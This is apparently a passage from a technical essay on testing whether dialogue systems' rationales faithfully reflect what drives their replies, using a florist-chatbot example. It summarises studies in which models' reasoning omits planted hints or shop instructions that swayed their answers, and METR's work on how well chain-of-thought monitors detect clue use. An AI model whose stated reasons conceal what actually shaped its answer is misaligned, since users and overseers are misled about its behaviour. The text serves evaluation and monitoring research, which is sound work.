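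Swapping and negating keep nearly all the words, including "I am so happy", which is almost the reply itself. If a model finds a reply more likely only because it has just read the same words, the altered version will raise the reply's probability as much as the original does. The evidence for TBS doesn't rule this out. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the probe on TBS, though, and its extra training may have made it more sensitive to logic than DialoGPT was.

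After training on half of the valid explanations, BART-base scored only around 60% on broken logic, and a larger version did no better. Part of that score may come from a shortcut, since no valid explanation contains "does not cause". CEDAR's scores are now out of date because current models are much better at spotting a reversed cause. However, a model that can spot a bad reason when asked may still ignore the reason when it writes a reply.

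### Running the test on a current system

The same kinds of edit work on a system's own rationale. The tester keeps the dialogue history and instructions fixed, changes the rationale, and lets the system write the reply again:

| Edit | Flower-shop example | If the reply changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | No rationale | Having the text made a difference | The system can manage without it |
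| Truncate | Keep only the first of three inferences | The missing part mattered | The first part was enough |
| Paraphrase | "Roses stand for love" | The wording matters, so the other edits are hard to interpret | The wording probably doesn't matter |
| Corrupt | "A rose is a symbol of mourning" | The content matters, if the change is the one predicted | The system ignored the reason or corrected it |
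| Swap | A sentence from another dialogue | The text had some effect, perhaps only by distracting | This text had little effect |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes removing reasoning steps, which tests whether a model needs them, from injecting errors, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. A strong model may not need the sentence about love, because it can infer the same thing from the word "wife". The same model may still avoid roses if the sentence is changed to link roses to mourning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the direct route from prompt to answer as a shortcut around the reasoning, and in dialogue the whole history provides such a shortcut.

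Deleting a rationale also shortens the input, and extra text can help a model just by giving it more computation before it answers. A fair control replaces the rationale with neutral text of the same length, such as a sentence about the shop's opening hours. Corrupted sentences should also be about as fluent as the originals, because otherwise the system may be reacting to odd English, as DialoGPT did. The tester can check fluency by comparing the sentences' average probability per token under the same model.

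People need to read the edits too. Zhang and Wu (2026) had a language model write the edits for their question-answering study, *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, and then checked a sample by hand. They found that 42 of 48 corruptions were valid, but only 36 of 50 paraphrases meant to be harmless strictly kept the meaning, or 43 by a looser standard.

A conversation has no answer letter to compare, and the wording will differ between almost any two runs. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a change, such as whether the reply suggests red roses. Another option is to measure the probability of the original reply, much as DOCTOR's helpfulness filter did with human replies. It is also necessary to rerun the unedited rationale, to see how much the replies vary by themselves. If about half the replies suggest roses, the margin of error for the difference between two versions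 is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

where n is the number of runs per version. With 50 runs, a difference below about 20 percentage points could be chance. With 200 runs, the margin is about 10 points.

Here are invented results for two systems, as the share of 200 replies that suggest red roses:

| Rationale | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% |
| Original, run again | 57% | 62% |
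| Paraphrase | 58% | 59% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 31% | 33% |
| "A rose is a symbol of mourning" | 8% | 58% |

Both systems suggest roses more often with the rationale than with neutral text, so this comparison alone cannot distinguish them. In System A, changing the reason reverses the effect, which is good evidence that the stated reason matters. System B may be responding only to the word "rose", or a learned association between red roses and love may be silently overriding the false sentence. The tester can separate these explanations by using a premise the system cannot check, such as "people in this town give red roses only at funerals". If System B still suggests roses to the husband, the word is the more likely explanation.

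A rationale can contain the same reason twice. If a log includes both "a rose is a symbol of love" and "red roses are romantic", deleting only one may not change the reply, because the other is enough to produce it. The tester should also delete related sentences together.

Rationales with several parts need similar care. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) describes a dialogue system that writes four parts before it replies: the context, the person's thinking, their emotion and a plan for supporting them. If a tester changes the emotion from grief to anger but keeps the plan to offer condolences, the reply may stay the same because it follows the plan. This test measures only the effect the emotion has apart from the plan. To measure the full effect, the tester can let the system rewrite the plan after the emotion is changed.

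*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) notes that closed models often have integrity checks that make it difficult to alter their reasoning traces. When the researchers put the altered reasoning into the conversation instead, models frequently treated it as something the user had written. A tester can still edit the chosen inference in a system such as ConvoSense-E.

### Which models depend on what they write

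Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, used a form of truncation on commonsense and other "soft" reasoning questions. All were multiple choice, and none involved dialogue. The researchers first had a model answer without reasoning, then had it reason, and measured its confidence in its final answer after each step:

cᵢ = P(A | Q, r₁, …, rᵢ)

Q is the question, A is the final answer, and r₁ to rᵢ are the reasoning steps so far. The model's confidence in A should change as steps are added if the reasoning determines the answer, and stay nearly constant if the answer was fixed beforehand.

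One study compared how often three kinds of model changed their first answer after reasoning. Instruction-tuned models, which learn from examples and human feedback to follow requests, did so in 25% of cases, and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, did so in 65%. The instruction-tuned models' confidence usually stayed flat except on hard science questions, which suggests that much of their reasoning was post hoc. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B's confidence was often flat, while QwQ-32B's moved more, even when its answer didn't change.

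The 65% is easier to interpret alongside the model's accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, the largest distilled model got 19% right without reasoning and 86% with it. Random guessing would get 20%, so the model's answer without reasoning was little more than a guess, and a random guess would differ from the later answer 80% of the time. The model clearly depended on the reasoning text, but it usually had no informed answer to revise. An instruction-tuned model of the same size got 87% without reasoning and 86% with it.

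The distilled models' confidence often jumped near the end of the chain, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the models needed the whole chain to reach the answer. But the last step often states the answer, and the models may have just copied it, as the small Qwen model did in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Removing the stated answer from the last step and measuring again would help to distinguish between these explanations.

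The researchers also planted hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. In some distilled models, the reasoning never mentioned the hint, yet confidence in the hinted answer rose as the steps accumulated. This reasoning influenced the answer but left out a main cause. QwQ-32B's reasoning sometimes did mention the hint, but the model's confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and barely changed. In those cases, the reasoning named the cause correctly but had little influence of its own on the answer.

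If editing a stated inference leaves the reply unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the inference didn't affect the reply. A florist's dialogue system may infer that roses stand for love as soon as it reads "wife", choose roses, and then write that inference down. Editing the written inference would not change the reply, even though the original wording accurately described how the system reached it.

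### Intervention studies from 2026

The main intervention studies published in 2026 tested tasks such as question answering, classification and mathematics. None of the studies described below tested dialogue, and published intervention tests on current dialogue systems are hard to find.

Zhang and Wu studied a pipeline in which one call to a model answers a question and writes a rationale, and a second call checks whether the evidence supports the answer. They kept the evidence and answer fixed on 400 questions and changed only the rationale. When the second call's prompt didn't mention checking the rationale, paraphrasing it changed the verdict in at most 2.5% of cases, and corrupting it changed the verdict in 10 to 22%. When the prompt did ask the model to check the rationale, corrupting it changed 34 to 55% of verdicts.

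The final answers changed less often, in 2 to 30% of cases. In one dataset, replacing a name or date in the rationale changed 34% of the verdicts but only 2% of the answers. A tester who checked only the answers would have thought the rationale mattered much less than one who checked only the verdicts. Similarly, in a conversation, editing the stated inference might turn a warm reply cold without changing its suggestion of roses.

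Removing a correct rationale changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point, while corrupted rationales lowered it by as much as 17 points. The second call had not written the rationale, so the study doesn't show whether models use their own reasoning. As with DOCTOR, a separate step received the finished rationale as input, although here the same model usually handled both steps.

Han and colleagues tested models on their own reasoning. They inserted a flawed argument at the start of the reasoning of 12 open models and let them continue. The benchmark has 7,186 problems across seven tasks, from mathematics to legal decisions. To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions:

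- Its reasoning and answer were consistent, with and without the insertion. It could change position only if it identified the reason for doing so.
- The insertion changed the position of its later reasoning or its answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. But the definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, because its position hasn't changed. Most people would call that good reasoning. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all rationales misdescribe their answers. Unfaithfulness was most common in mathematics and code and less common in law and paper reviews, which leave more room for argument. Conversation also leaves a lot of room for argument, but its rate of unfaithfulness may differ from those in both groups.

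Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed. They call this share necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and counted how often it recovered the answer, which they call sufficiency. Their score is high when sentences matter individually and no single one is enough:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

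The study tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including CommonsenseQA. For OpenAI's o4-mini, necessity was 74 to 88% on five of the six tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 15% or less on all six, and for GPT-5.4, it was 0.1% when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. Necessity can also differ greatly between tasks for the same model. For Nemotron-Ultra, it was 69% on commonsense questions and 6% on film reviews. A developer can't assume that a result from either task will hold for conversation or for the newer flagship models.

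In mathematics, the model Kimi-K2.5 got 96% right with written reasoning and only 2% without it, yet its necessity was just 1%, meaning that hardly any single sentence was indispensable. Deleting whole rationales would have shown the large effect of written reasoning, but not how little depended on any one sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundant reasons can't explain low necessity, because GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent routes to its answer. This seems to be a mistake, because their inequality allows at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to make each sentence dispensable, as in the log with two sentences about romance.

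They also conclude that reinforcement learning makes models use their reasoning. Their evidence is o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. But DeepSeek made its R1 models of those sizes by distillation, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models depend on their reasoning text. The reasoning models in that study, which were trained with reinforcement learning, rarely changed their answers. Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning could reduce faithfulness. A model's training method is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses its reasoning, which is better tested directly.

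Two smaller experiments by Basu and Chakraborty are useful for designing a dialogue test. In the first, they wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models whose sentences had seldom mattered, necessity rose from 3–18% on one-sided reviews to 28–35% on the conflicting ones. The florist's test set should therefore include customers who want something romantic for a wife who dislikes strong scents, because an easy request may not require the stated inference. In the second experiment, they asked a model to explain why each step was necessary. Necessity was 15.4% with this prompt and 14.1% without it, so the model wrote more about the importance of its steps without depending on them much more.

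### Removing the inference from the model

Editing a sentence leaves the model's own knowledge in place, so the model can restore what the tester has deleted. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove the knowledge too. Their test works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, and again after reasoning. The test uses only questions where the two answers match.
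2. A program splits the reasoning into sentences.
3. For one sentence at a time, further training makes its content words less likely. This changes only a part of the network that seems to store facts.
4. The altered model answers the question directly, without any reasoning in its input.
5. If removing any one sentence changes the answer, the reasoning counts as faithful.

For the florist's system, the tester would weaken the association between roses and love, then ask for a reply with no rationale. If the system suggested red roses before and now suggests tulips, it probably relied on that association even when it didn't state it.

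The researchers checked that unlearning made each sentence less likely and that the model still gave the same answers to 20 other questions. Across four small models and four sets of questions, 22 to 71% of the chains counted as faithful by this method, compared with 16 to 65% when the researchers inserted a mistake into the text and checked whether the answer changed. Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons, as one would expect if models often restore what an edit removes.

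Tutek and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because the training may fail to remove the knowledge, or the model may have a second good reason for its answer. The lowest result, 22%, came from the case where training reduced the sentences' probability least, by about 19%.

The figure can also be too high, because the training sometimes does other damage. In the case with the highest result, about 3% of answers to the other questions changed each time a sentence was removed. If a chain has five sentences and the accidents are independent, at least one accidental change will occur in

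1 − 0.969⁵ ≈ 15%

of chains. That is far below 71%, but a tester should do this calculation before interpreting a small effect. For the 22% result, the same calculation gives about 9%.

In a study of 100 cases, people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step. A builder who highlights the most convincing sentence in a log will often highlight one that had little effect.

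Unlearning requires access to the model's weights and a separate round of training for every sentence. It also excludes cases where the rationale changed the reply, because the replies with and without the rationale have to match. When a commonsense error appears only if the system writes a rationale, editing the rationale is the better test.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, temporarily removed concepts instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They switched off the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. This sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while switching off random features had almost no effect.

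The overlap between the two sets of features was a poor predictor of the size of the drop. High overlap raised the chance of an above-average effect only from 50% to about 54%. If a feature for love were active in both the florist's rationale and its direct reply, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the feature affected the reply. Someone would need to switch the feature off to test this. This study used only question answering and mathematics.

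In a long trace, the same problem arises between steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that logically support a conclusion with those that help to predict it. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the florist's system suggests red roses with probability 0.5 after its whole trace, 0.3 after only the steps that support the suggestion, and 0.1 with no trace. The whole trace raises the log probability by log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.61, and the supporting steps alone raise it by log(0.3 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.10. The remaining 0.51, or about 32%, comes from steps that don't appear to support the suggestion, such as an early draft that already mentioned roses. On mathematics and multi-step questions, a larger remaining share at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

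Truncation is especially weak for judging a single rationale. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with existing labels of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, using balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. With the model Qwen3, truncation, which makes the model answer early, scored between 0.51 and 0.72, depending on the dataset, and the confidence measure from Lewis-Lim and colleagues scored between 0.55 and 0.72. The paper's own detector, which tracks the model's internal activity, averaged 0.75. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the labels. Even so, an engineer who truncates one rationale and sees the florist's system suggest roses again has learned very little about that reply.

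## Checking what a rationale leaves out

Editing a rationale tests only what is in it. In the florist's system, a tester can show that "a rose is a symbol of love" changed the reply without learning about the shop's instruction to promote red roses, because the log doesn't mention it. To look for omissions, the tester has to change the conversation or the system's instructions and then check whether the rationale mentions what changed.

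### Which factors a rationale should mention

A suggestion to buy red roses depends on more assumptions than anyone could write down. For example, the husband must be able to tell red from yellow, his wife must be alive, the shop must sell to the public, and the price of roses must not double before he pays. If any of these were false, the reply should be different. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* adds that any account of a language model's computation in ordinary sentences has to leave things out, because the computation is spread across a network that does many things at once.

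That paper suggests that an explanation is detailed enough if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction, but notes that such an explanation can still omit the cue that changed the answer. For example, someone who reads that roses stand for love will correctly predict red roses without learning about the surplus in the cold room.

A more usable standard is that a rationale should mention any factor whose change would alter the reply. Before applying it, the tester must list which factors to change, what to change them to, and how large a difference in the replies counts. The instruction belongs on the list because the shop could easily end its promotion tomorrow, but implausible changes don't need testing.

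The tester should also remove related factors together, as with duplicate reasons in a rationale. For example, the shop's instruction and a persona line ("You are a hopeless romantic") would each be enough to produce roses. A rationale could meet the standard by uselessly repeating the entire conversation, so the tester must also count how often it mentions things that made no difference.

### Omissions built into the format

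ConvoSense-E selects one inference, so if three factors meet the standard, it will usually cover only one. DOCTOR writes three question-answer pairs, but the last is nearly a guess at the reply, which leaves room for about two factors. The fixed lists of relations are a bigger restriction. Neither ConceptNet nor ATOMIC has a relation for "the operator's instructions require this", so a system limited to their relations has no proper place to record the shop's instruction, however well it is trained.

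A builder can add a free-text line where the system states which instructions, persona lines or customer details affected the reply. The system may still leave it blank or write something harmless, so the free-text line needs testing too.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests come from question answering. *Lie to Me* used this procedure:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
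3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts the case as influenced. All other cases drop out.
4. A classifier reads the model's reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgment rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced cases

The study covered 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five of these consist of added text, and they produced 10,276 influenced cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied just as much with the kind of hint:

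| What the hint says | Influenced cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge other people's opinions and their own supposed earlier statements. This is a problem for dialogue, since both are common in conversation.

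Some cases counted as influenced may be accidents, because even a slight change to the prompt can change a model's answer. The sixth hint gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. It added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also accidents, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest could be as high as 231 ÷ 464 ≈ 50%. For the unauthorised-access hint, 186 accidents would be less than 6% of the cases. Weak cues therefore need a control, such as an added sentence that points to no answer.

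*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that three small models mentioned the hint much less often, leaving it out in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced their answers. The paper uses additional samples to argue that many of these were mere omissions. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it reached about 0.9 for Google's Gemma model.

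But anything a model mentions occasionally will turn up if someone draws enough samples. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance for 16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and 87% of single chains would still leave the professor out. An engineer who samples sixteen rationales for one conversation will probably find the cause, but a customer who reads one probably won't.

The same paper measures how much a hint can influence an answer through a rationale that never mentions it, an effect that Lewis-Lim and colleagues also saw in distilled models. The researchers swapped rationales between runs with and without the hint. To use invented numbers, suppose the flower shop's system suggests red roses 20% of the time without the shop's instruction. If the tester adds the instruction but keeps the old rationale, the figure rises to 45%, a direct effect of 25 points. If the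 tester leaves the instruction out but supplies a rationale that the system wrote with the instruction present, the figure is 40%, an indirect effect of 20 points.

In the paper's tests with the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for every model and set of questions. The sentence about love may therefore be both a result of the promotion and a cause of the reply.

### Correlating shifts with mentions

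Hint tests use a few rather blunt cues, and they ignore any influence too weak to flip the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, introduced a test that measures smaller influences, also for tasks with a fixed set of answers:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible answer.
2. Insert a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, and discard insertions that make no sense.
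3. Run the model again and measure how far the probabilities moved.
4. Check whether the new explanation contains the inserted word.
5. Repeat this for many insertions, and correlate the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentions the word.

The shift is half the sum of the changes in probability:

shift = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the insertion. Suppose a customer writes "I need flowers for my wife", and the florist's system suggests roses with probability 0.6, tulips with 0.3 and lilies with 0.1. After the tester inserts "elderly" before "wife", these become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The shift is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4.

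Here are four such insertions and three imaginary systems whose replies shift equally but whose rationales differ:

| Inserted word | Shift | System A mentions it | System B mentions it | System C mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grieving | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| elderly | 0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| tall | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| busy | 0.0 | No | No | Yes |
| **Correlation** | | **0.97** | **0.24** | **None** |

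System C repeats whatever the customer wrote. It would get a perfect score on an older test, which Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023, because that test checks only whether explanations mention the words that changed the answer. It gets no credit on the correlational test, because it mentions every word whether or not that word affected the answer.

Siegel and colleagues found a real model similar to System C. When the largest Llama 2 model answered multiple-choice commonsense questions and then explained its answers, it left out the influential word only 24% of the time. That was its best result on the older test, but the correlation was just 0.08 because its long explanations repeated much of the question. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.41.

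*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, covered 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. It answered with 99.8% confidence that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model answered with 93.8% confidence that he was outdoors, and its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground. The explanation is sensible but doesn't mention the added word, so a reader would have little reason to ask about the building's colour.

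The researchers made 20,000 insertions in each of three sets of questions, two of which test common sense. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. However, the correlation is flawed because it favours short explanations when influential words are rare. In one set, only 1.4% of insertions changed the largest Qwen model's answer.

Invented numbers can show the flaw. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inserted details change the florist's reply. A terse rationale mentions 40% of those 20 and 2% of the other 980, while a fuller one mentions 80% and 20%. A simpler version of the test, which records only whether the reply changed, gives a correlation of 0.32 for the terse rationale and 0.21 for the fuller one, although the fuller one mentions twice as many of the details that changed the reply. If half the details had changed the reply, with the same mention rates, the correlation would be higher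 for the fuller rationale, at 0.60 compared with 0.47.

The 2025 study avoided this problem by having instruction-tuned models write explanations of different lengths and scoring how well the mentions in those explanations separated influential words from the rest, on a scale from 0.5 (no information) to 1. Larger models did better on this measure too. The simpler correlation is also useful because it needs no access to a model's probabilities and it predicted 92% of the variation in the original scores.

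*Lie to Me*, by contrast, found almost no relationship between size and acknowledgment. A line fitted to the number of parameters each model uses at a time explained only 7% of the variation. The two results are compatible because *Lie to Me* compares 12 models with very different training, while the other study compares models within families. The tasks also differ. Siegel and colleagues point out that on ordinary commonsense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find plausible. A larger model can then score well by giving the explanation a person would give. With a misleading hint, or a shop that wants to clear its cold room, the plausible reason differs from the real one, so the size trend may not hold.

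### Running the tests on conversations

A tester can use the same methods on a dialogue system by changing something in its input and keeping the rest of the history fixed. It helps to decide in advance what an acknowledgment would look like:

| Factor | Change | Counts as an acknowledgment | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's instruction | Remove "push red roses" | "The shop wants to sell red roses" | "Red roses are popular" |
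| Persona line | "hopeless romantic" becomes "practical" | "My persona favours romantic gifts" | "Roses are romantic" |
| Speaker's gender | Daniel becomes Danielle | "Men usually give their wives roses" | "He needs flowers" |
| Someone's opinion | Add "my brother says tulips" | "His brother suggested tulips" | "Tulips are cheerful" |

The gender test is worth running even though few people would expect gender to come up in a florist's rationale. Siegel and colleagues describe a study of hiring, loan and university admission decisions in which eight leading models had biases that never appeared in their explanations. These included gender, race and religion, but also less obvious factors such as how formally an applicant wrote. The tester should change only the customer's name and pronouns, because turning the wife into a husband as well would change two people at once.

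Because a dialogue system samples its replies, the tester usually can't say that a factor changed one particular reply. Shares are enough, however. Suppose the system suggests red roses in 60% of 200 runs with the shop's instruction and in 20% of 200 runs without it. Then at least

(0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 67%

of the rose suggestions made under the instruction would not have happened without it. If the rationale acknowledges the instruction in only 10% of them, at least 57% of the rose suggestions come with a rationale that omits a decisive factor.

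For a correlational version, the tester could insert 50 details, such as a job, an allergy or a budget, into the customer's messages one at a time. For each detail, the tester measures how far the mix of suggested flowers shifts over repeated runs and how often that detail appears in the rationale as a reason. Random adjectives make it easy to generate thousands of cases automatically, but a builder will learn more from details that customers really mention.

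### Deciding what counts as a mention

The line between the last two columns of the table is harder to draw in practice, and results depend heavily on who draws it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases as in *Lie to Me*, which is by the same researcher. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three LLM judges for the cases without a match raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gave 69.7%. (The paper's breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82% for the phrase search alone, so the 74.4% is less certain than the other two figures.)

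The two methods disagreed most on the professor hint. The combined search and panel found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method found one, and in two cases only Sonnet did. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts the mention of the professor as an acknowledgment. Sonnet does not, because it concludes that the model reached B through its own analysis and that the professor was not a reason.

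Young considers both readings defensible, and the text does support either one. But the model had chosen a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have arrived at B independently is probably false. A reader of that chain learns that the professor had an opinion but is misled about its effect. A tester should therefore record both whether each rationale mentions the factor and whether it presents the factor as a reason. For example, the rationale "the shop has plenty of red roses, but I chose them because they stand for love" mentions the shop's supply but doesn't present it as a reason.

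The choice of classifier can also reverse comparisons between models. Switching from the combined method to Sonnet moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh of 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. A builder therefore can't pick the more open of two models by comparing rates from papers that used different classifiers. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while the newer study found 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the combined method, although its hints were also more explicit.

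Young recommends publishing the classifier's full prompt and reporting a range from at least two classifiers. This is cheap, since Sonnet judged all 10,276 cases for $49. Because the study had no human labels, it shows how much the classifiers disagree but not which one is closer to a careful reader's judgment. For a dialogue system, it would be sensible to have people label a couple of hundred rationales first.

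### When the trace contains more than the answer

A reasoning model produces two texts that might mention a factor, the trace and the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched them separately for keywords related to the hint. The data came from the same experiment, this time with all six kinds of hint and 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
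|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with keywords only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The 55.4% figure probably overstates how much the models conceal. In most of the cases that Young examined from the models with the highest rates, the answer was a single letter with no explanation. GPT-OSS-120B gave such an answer in 447 of 452 cases with the grader hint. The prompt had asked for exactly one answer, and a model that replies only "C" leaves out its reasoning about the subject as well as any mention of the hint. The keywords also included everyday words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens.

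Other cases are harder to excuse. In one question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, the hint pointed to the claim that mineral deposits are less likely to form on their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a reason for a different option. Its final answer was the hinted option, supported by an argument absent from the trace, that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine with fewer minerals. The florist's system could likewise consider the promotion in its trace and then write a short rationale about love.

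A builder who has access to both texts should compare them and flag any factor that appears only in the trace. This is quicker than a hint test and works on ordinary conversations without planted hints. It can't catch the cases in the last row of the table, where neither text contained a keyword. For those, the tester still has to change the input and see whether the reply changes.

### What an incomplete trace is still good for

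In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responds to earlier hint studies. It examines whether a trace contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, which is a weaker requirement than containing every factor that influenced the model's answer.

The researchers gave three models, including Claude Opus 4, mathematics problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others had to be worked out. The researchers classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it wrote no reasoning.

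In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. This standard is generous, since a trace could pass by correctly calculating 7 + 8 × 2 while claiming that the sum had come in a dream. When METR passed only traces that acknowledged using the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

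In another test, OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues. It detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, so an incomplete trace can still reveal that the model used a clue.

This is good evidence for monitoring the trace when a model can't do the task without writing things down. If a travel assistant has to combine three hotel rates and a discount, the trace will probably show where the total came from, and an elaborate plan to mislead a customer would probably leave signs too. It is much weaker evidence for everyday replies. METR says there is no strong reason to expect a simple clue to appear in the trace, because the model can use it without writing anything. A persona line, a customer's gender and an instruction to push red roses are all simple clues of this kind.

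The detector did nearly as well on simple clues, catching about 99% of them on average, but the difficulty of the mathematics helped it. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without proper working. Nobody expects working behind a suggestion like "Perhaps red roses?", so a monitor reading the florist's trace would see nothing missing.

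## Showing rationales to users

Someone who monitors a system can read thousands of traces and learn what is normal, but the florist's customer reads one rationale while trying to buy flowers and cannot test it. He can only decide whether to take the advice, and a rationale is useful to him if it helps him decide well.

Suppose the husband mentions that his wife's birthday party is in three weeks, and the system tells him to take a dozen red roses home today so that they'll be ready. A builder could show him any of these alongside the reply:

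| What the user sees | Flower-shop example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The raw trace | Several hundred words, with "cut roses keep for a month" somewhere in the middle | Few customers will read it |
| A summary of the trace | "Considered the occasion and how long the flowers need to last" | It may drop the faulty step |
| A post-hoc explanation | "Roses are a classic gift, and buying early saves you a trip" | It argues for the reply, right or wrong |
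| One assumption, put as a question | "I'm assuming that cut roses keep for three weeks. Does that sound right?" | It covers only one assumption, and the user has to answer |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning trace, while DeepSeek's R1 model makes the full text available. Some commercial chatbots also display statements of good intentions, such as "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental", which contain no inferences about the conversation. Companies change these displays often, so a builder who relies on one should check the provider's documentation for the exact model. A summary written for general users may also omit the inference that a particular reply depended on.

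### Trust is the wrong measure

A good display leads users to accept correct replies and reject faulty ones. An evaluator therefore needs two rates, the share of correct replies that users accept (a) and the share of faulty replies that they accept (f). If a fraction p of the replies are correct, then

share of good decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Asking people how much they trust the system is easier than measuring these rates, but trust and behaviour can change independently. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 NASA researchers edited texts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They did one task with ordinary links to source passages and the other with PaperTrail, which splits the model's answers into separate claims, marks those that the papers don't support, and lists what the answers left out.

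With PaperTrail, the researchers' average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they kept about as much of its text as before. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also found PaperTrail less usable. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface took effort away from editing, which people had only about 20 minutes to do. The study's measure counts changed words, so it can't distinguish leaving an error in from leaving a good paragraph alone.

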